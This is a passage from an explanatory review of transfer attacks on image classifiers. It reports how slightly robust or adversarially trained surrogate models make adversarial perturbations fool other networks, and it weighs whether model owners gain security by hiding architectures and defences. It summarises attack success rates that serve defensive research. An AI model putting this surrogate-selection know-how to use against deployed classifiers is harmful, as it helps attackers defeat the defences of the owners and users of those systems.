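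Too much robustness makes the surrogate worse again. On most of the convolutional networks, attacks worked best when the surrogate was trained against changes of length 0.1, and success fell as it became more robust than that. Transformers were easiest to fool with somewhat more robust surrogates. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can choose a length in between. Against adversarially trained targets, more robust surrogates did better, which agrees with the matching that Fenaux and colleagues found.

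To find out why slight robustness helps, Springer and colleagues altered photographs until the surrogate's last hidden layer responded to them as it did to a decoy image. They then checked whether other networks also responded similarly to the altered photograph and the decoy. With an ordinary surrogate, the average cosine similarity between ViT's responses to the two images was 0.066. It rose to 0.195 with a surrogate trained to resist perturbations of length 0.1, but was only 0.086 with one trained to resist length 5.

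Their explanation is that ordinary networks each rely on a somewhat different set of fragile features. A slightly robust network's features overlap with those of all the others, while a very robust network ignores many features that ordinary networks use. This also explains why robust surrogates did poorly in the tests of Fenaux and colleagues but are useful here, since the RobustBench models are trained to resist changes far larger than length 0.1.

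*Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes slightly robust surrogates as an accepted way to make targeted attacks transfer. With one such surrogate, its improved attack method raised the success rate against a Swin transformer from 23.2 to 41.6 percent.

### Robust models as a danger to other models

*Defense That Attacks* looks at untargeted attacks and concludes that adversarial training can make one model safer while endangering others. The researchers trained 36 architectures to resist changes of 2/255. For the transfer test, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The attacks could make changes of up to 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy.

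| Targets | No attack | Ordinary surrogates | Adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Adversarial training protected the targets well against attacks made with ordinary surrogates, but not against attacks made with other adversarially trained models. The researchers suggest that robust models rely on the same meaningful parts of an image. In one example, an adversarially trained network relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feathers and background. An attack that disrupts the bird's shape would then affect every model that relies on that shape.

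Adversarially trained surrogates also did better against ordinary targets here, while Fenaux and colleagues found the opposite. The perturbation budget probably explains much of the difference. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that, with a budget of 16/255, a simple attack made on a robust Swin transformer fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 6.2 percent for the same attack made on an ordinary ResNet-50. At 4/255, an attack made on a robust ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary version only 5.6 percent of the time. These tests also changed the surrogate's architecture, so they don't isolate the effect of the budget.

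The paper warns that a large budget can damage the image itself, so that models fail without sharing a weakness. But the ordinary ResNet-50 attack had the same budget and rarely worked, so the size of the changes alone can't explain the robust surrogate's success. The changes also had to affect something that the targets used.

The results for individual models in *Defense That Attacks* also give some idea of what attackers could gain from learning the architecture. For three ordinary targets, one surrogate was a smaller model from the same family. The table shows the target's accuracy under each attack, so lower numbers are better for the attacker.

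| Ordinary target | Ordinary surrogate, same family | Best ordinary surrogate, other family | Best adversarially trained surrogate, other family |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 | 8.45% | 15.05% | 10.10% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 14.35% | 26.00% | 27.35% |
| ViT-Base | 33.90% | 43.85% | 29.65% |

An ordinary surrogate from the target's own family lowered the target's accuracy by 7 to 12 points more than one from another family. This benefit is much larger than the one Fenaux and colleagues found for knowing whether a model is defended, although three targets at a large budget are weak evidence for a general figure. For two of the three targets, an adversarially trained surrogate from another family closed most or all of the gap. Public robust models may therefore weaken the protection an owner gets from hiding the architecture.

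Knowing a model's architecture helps an attacker much less if they are wrong about whether the model is defended. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a simple attack built on an ordinary ResNet-50 always fooled that model at a perturbation size of 4/255, but it fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4 percent of the time.

The harm from publishing a robust model falls mostly on the owners of other models, so its developer has little reason to consider it. According to *RobustBlack*, no developer of a top-20 defence in the RobustBench ranking for ImageNet had examined whether the design could help attackers. Still, one more release may add little danger. Attackers can already download dozens of defended models, and Fenaux and colleagues found that even the least robust ones worked as surrogates. A model with a new type of defence could do more harm, because attackers wouldn't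 have a matching surrogate yet.

### What outside testing finds

An owner who hides a defence may never learn that it is weak. One model that *RobustBlack* tested combined a robust classifier with an ordinary one and ranked second on RobustBench, which uses white-box attacks. However, it resisted several transfer attacks less well than older models with plain adversarial training did. The researchers suspect that its ordinary part shares weaknesses with ordinary surrogates. They could discover the poor results because the model was public. A company that used the same design in secret and ran only the standard white-box test would have thought it one of the best available.

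Open models also helped researchers find a flaw in how they tested transfer. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack added only 4.61 points to the error rate when Fenaux and colleagues used undefended surrogates, but 17.19 when they used defended ones. Many earlier tests had used only undefended surrogates, which made defences look stronger than they were. In the conference version of their paper, Fenaux and colleagues urge researchers to include defended surrogates when they test new attacks or defences. Owners can do this without publishing anything, but they probably wouldn't have known to if they had all kept their defended models secret.

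Fenaux and colleagues nevertheless think that secrecy could become more valuable if owners combined several defences and hid which one was in use. This would require defences with different weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested eight methods that clean an image before classification, ranging from blurring and JPEG compression to diffusion models, which remove noise step by step. Attacks made on another diffusion method succeeded against these eight 80.4 percent of the time on average at 4/255. All the systems used the same classifier, which the attacker knew, so the rate may be lower if the classifier is secret too. But if one image can defeat most of the cleaning methods, choosing among them at random will do little to protect the model.

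An owner can disclose some facts about a model without publishing everything. Customers such as hospitals and banks need to know whether a classifier is defended to judge its risks, and telling them would usually weaken security only slightly. Publishing the weights weakens it far more because it allows white-box attacks, but outside testers can examine the weights under a confidentiality agreement. Such a test is useful only if the testers are allowed to publish what they find and to look for new weaknesses. The test that BlackBerry commissioned for Cylance checked only known tricks.
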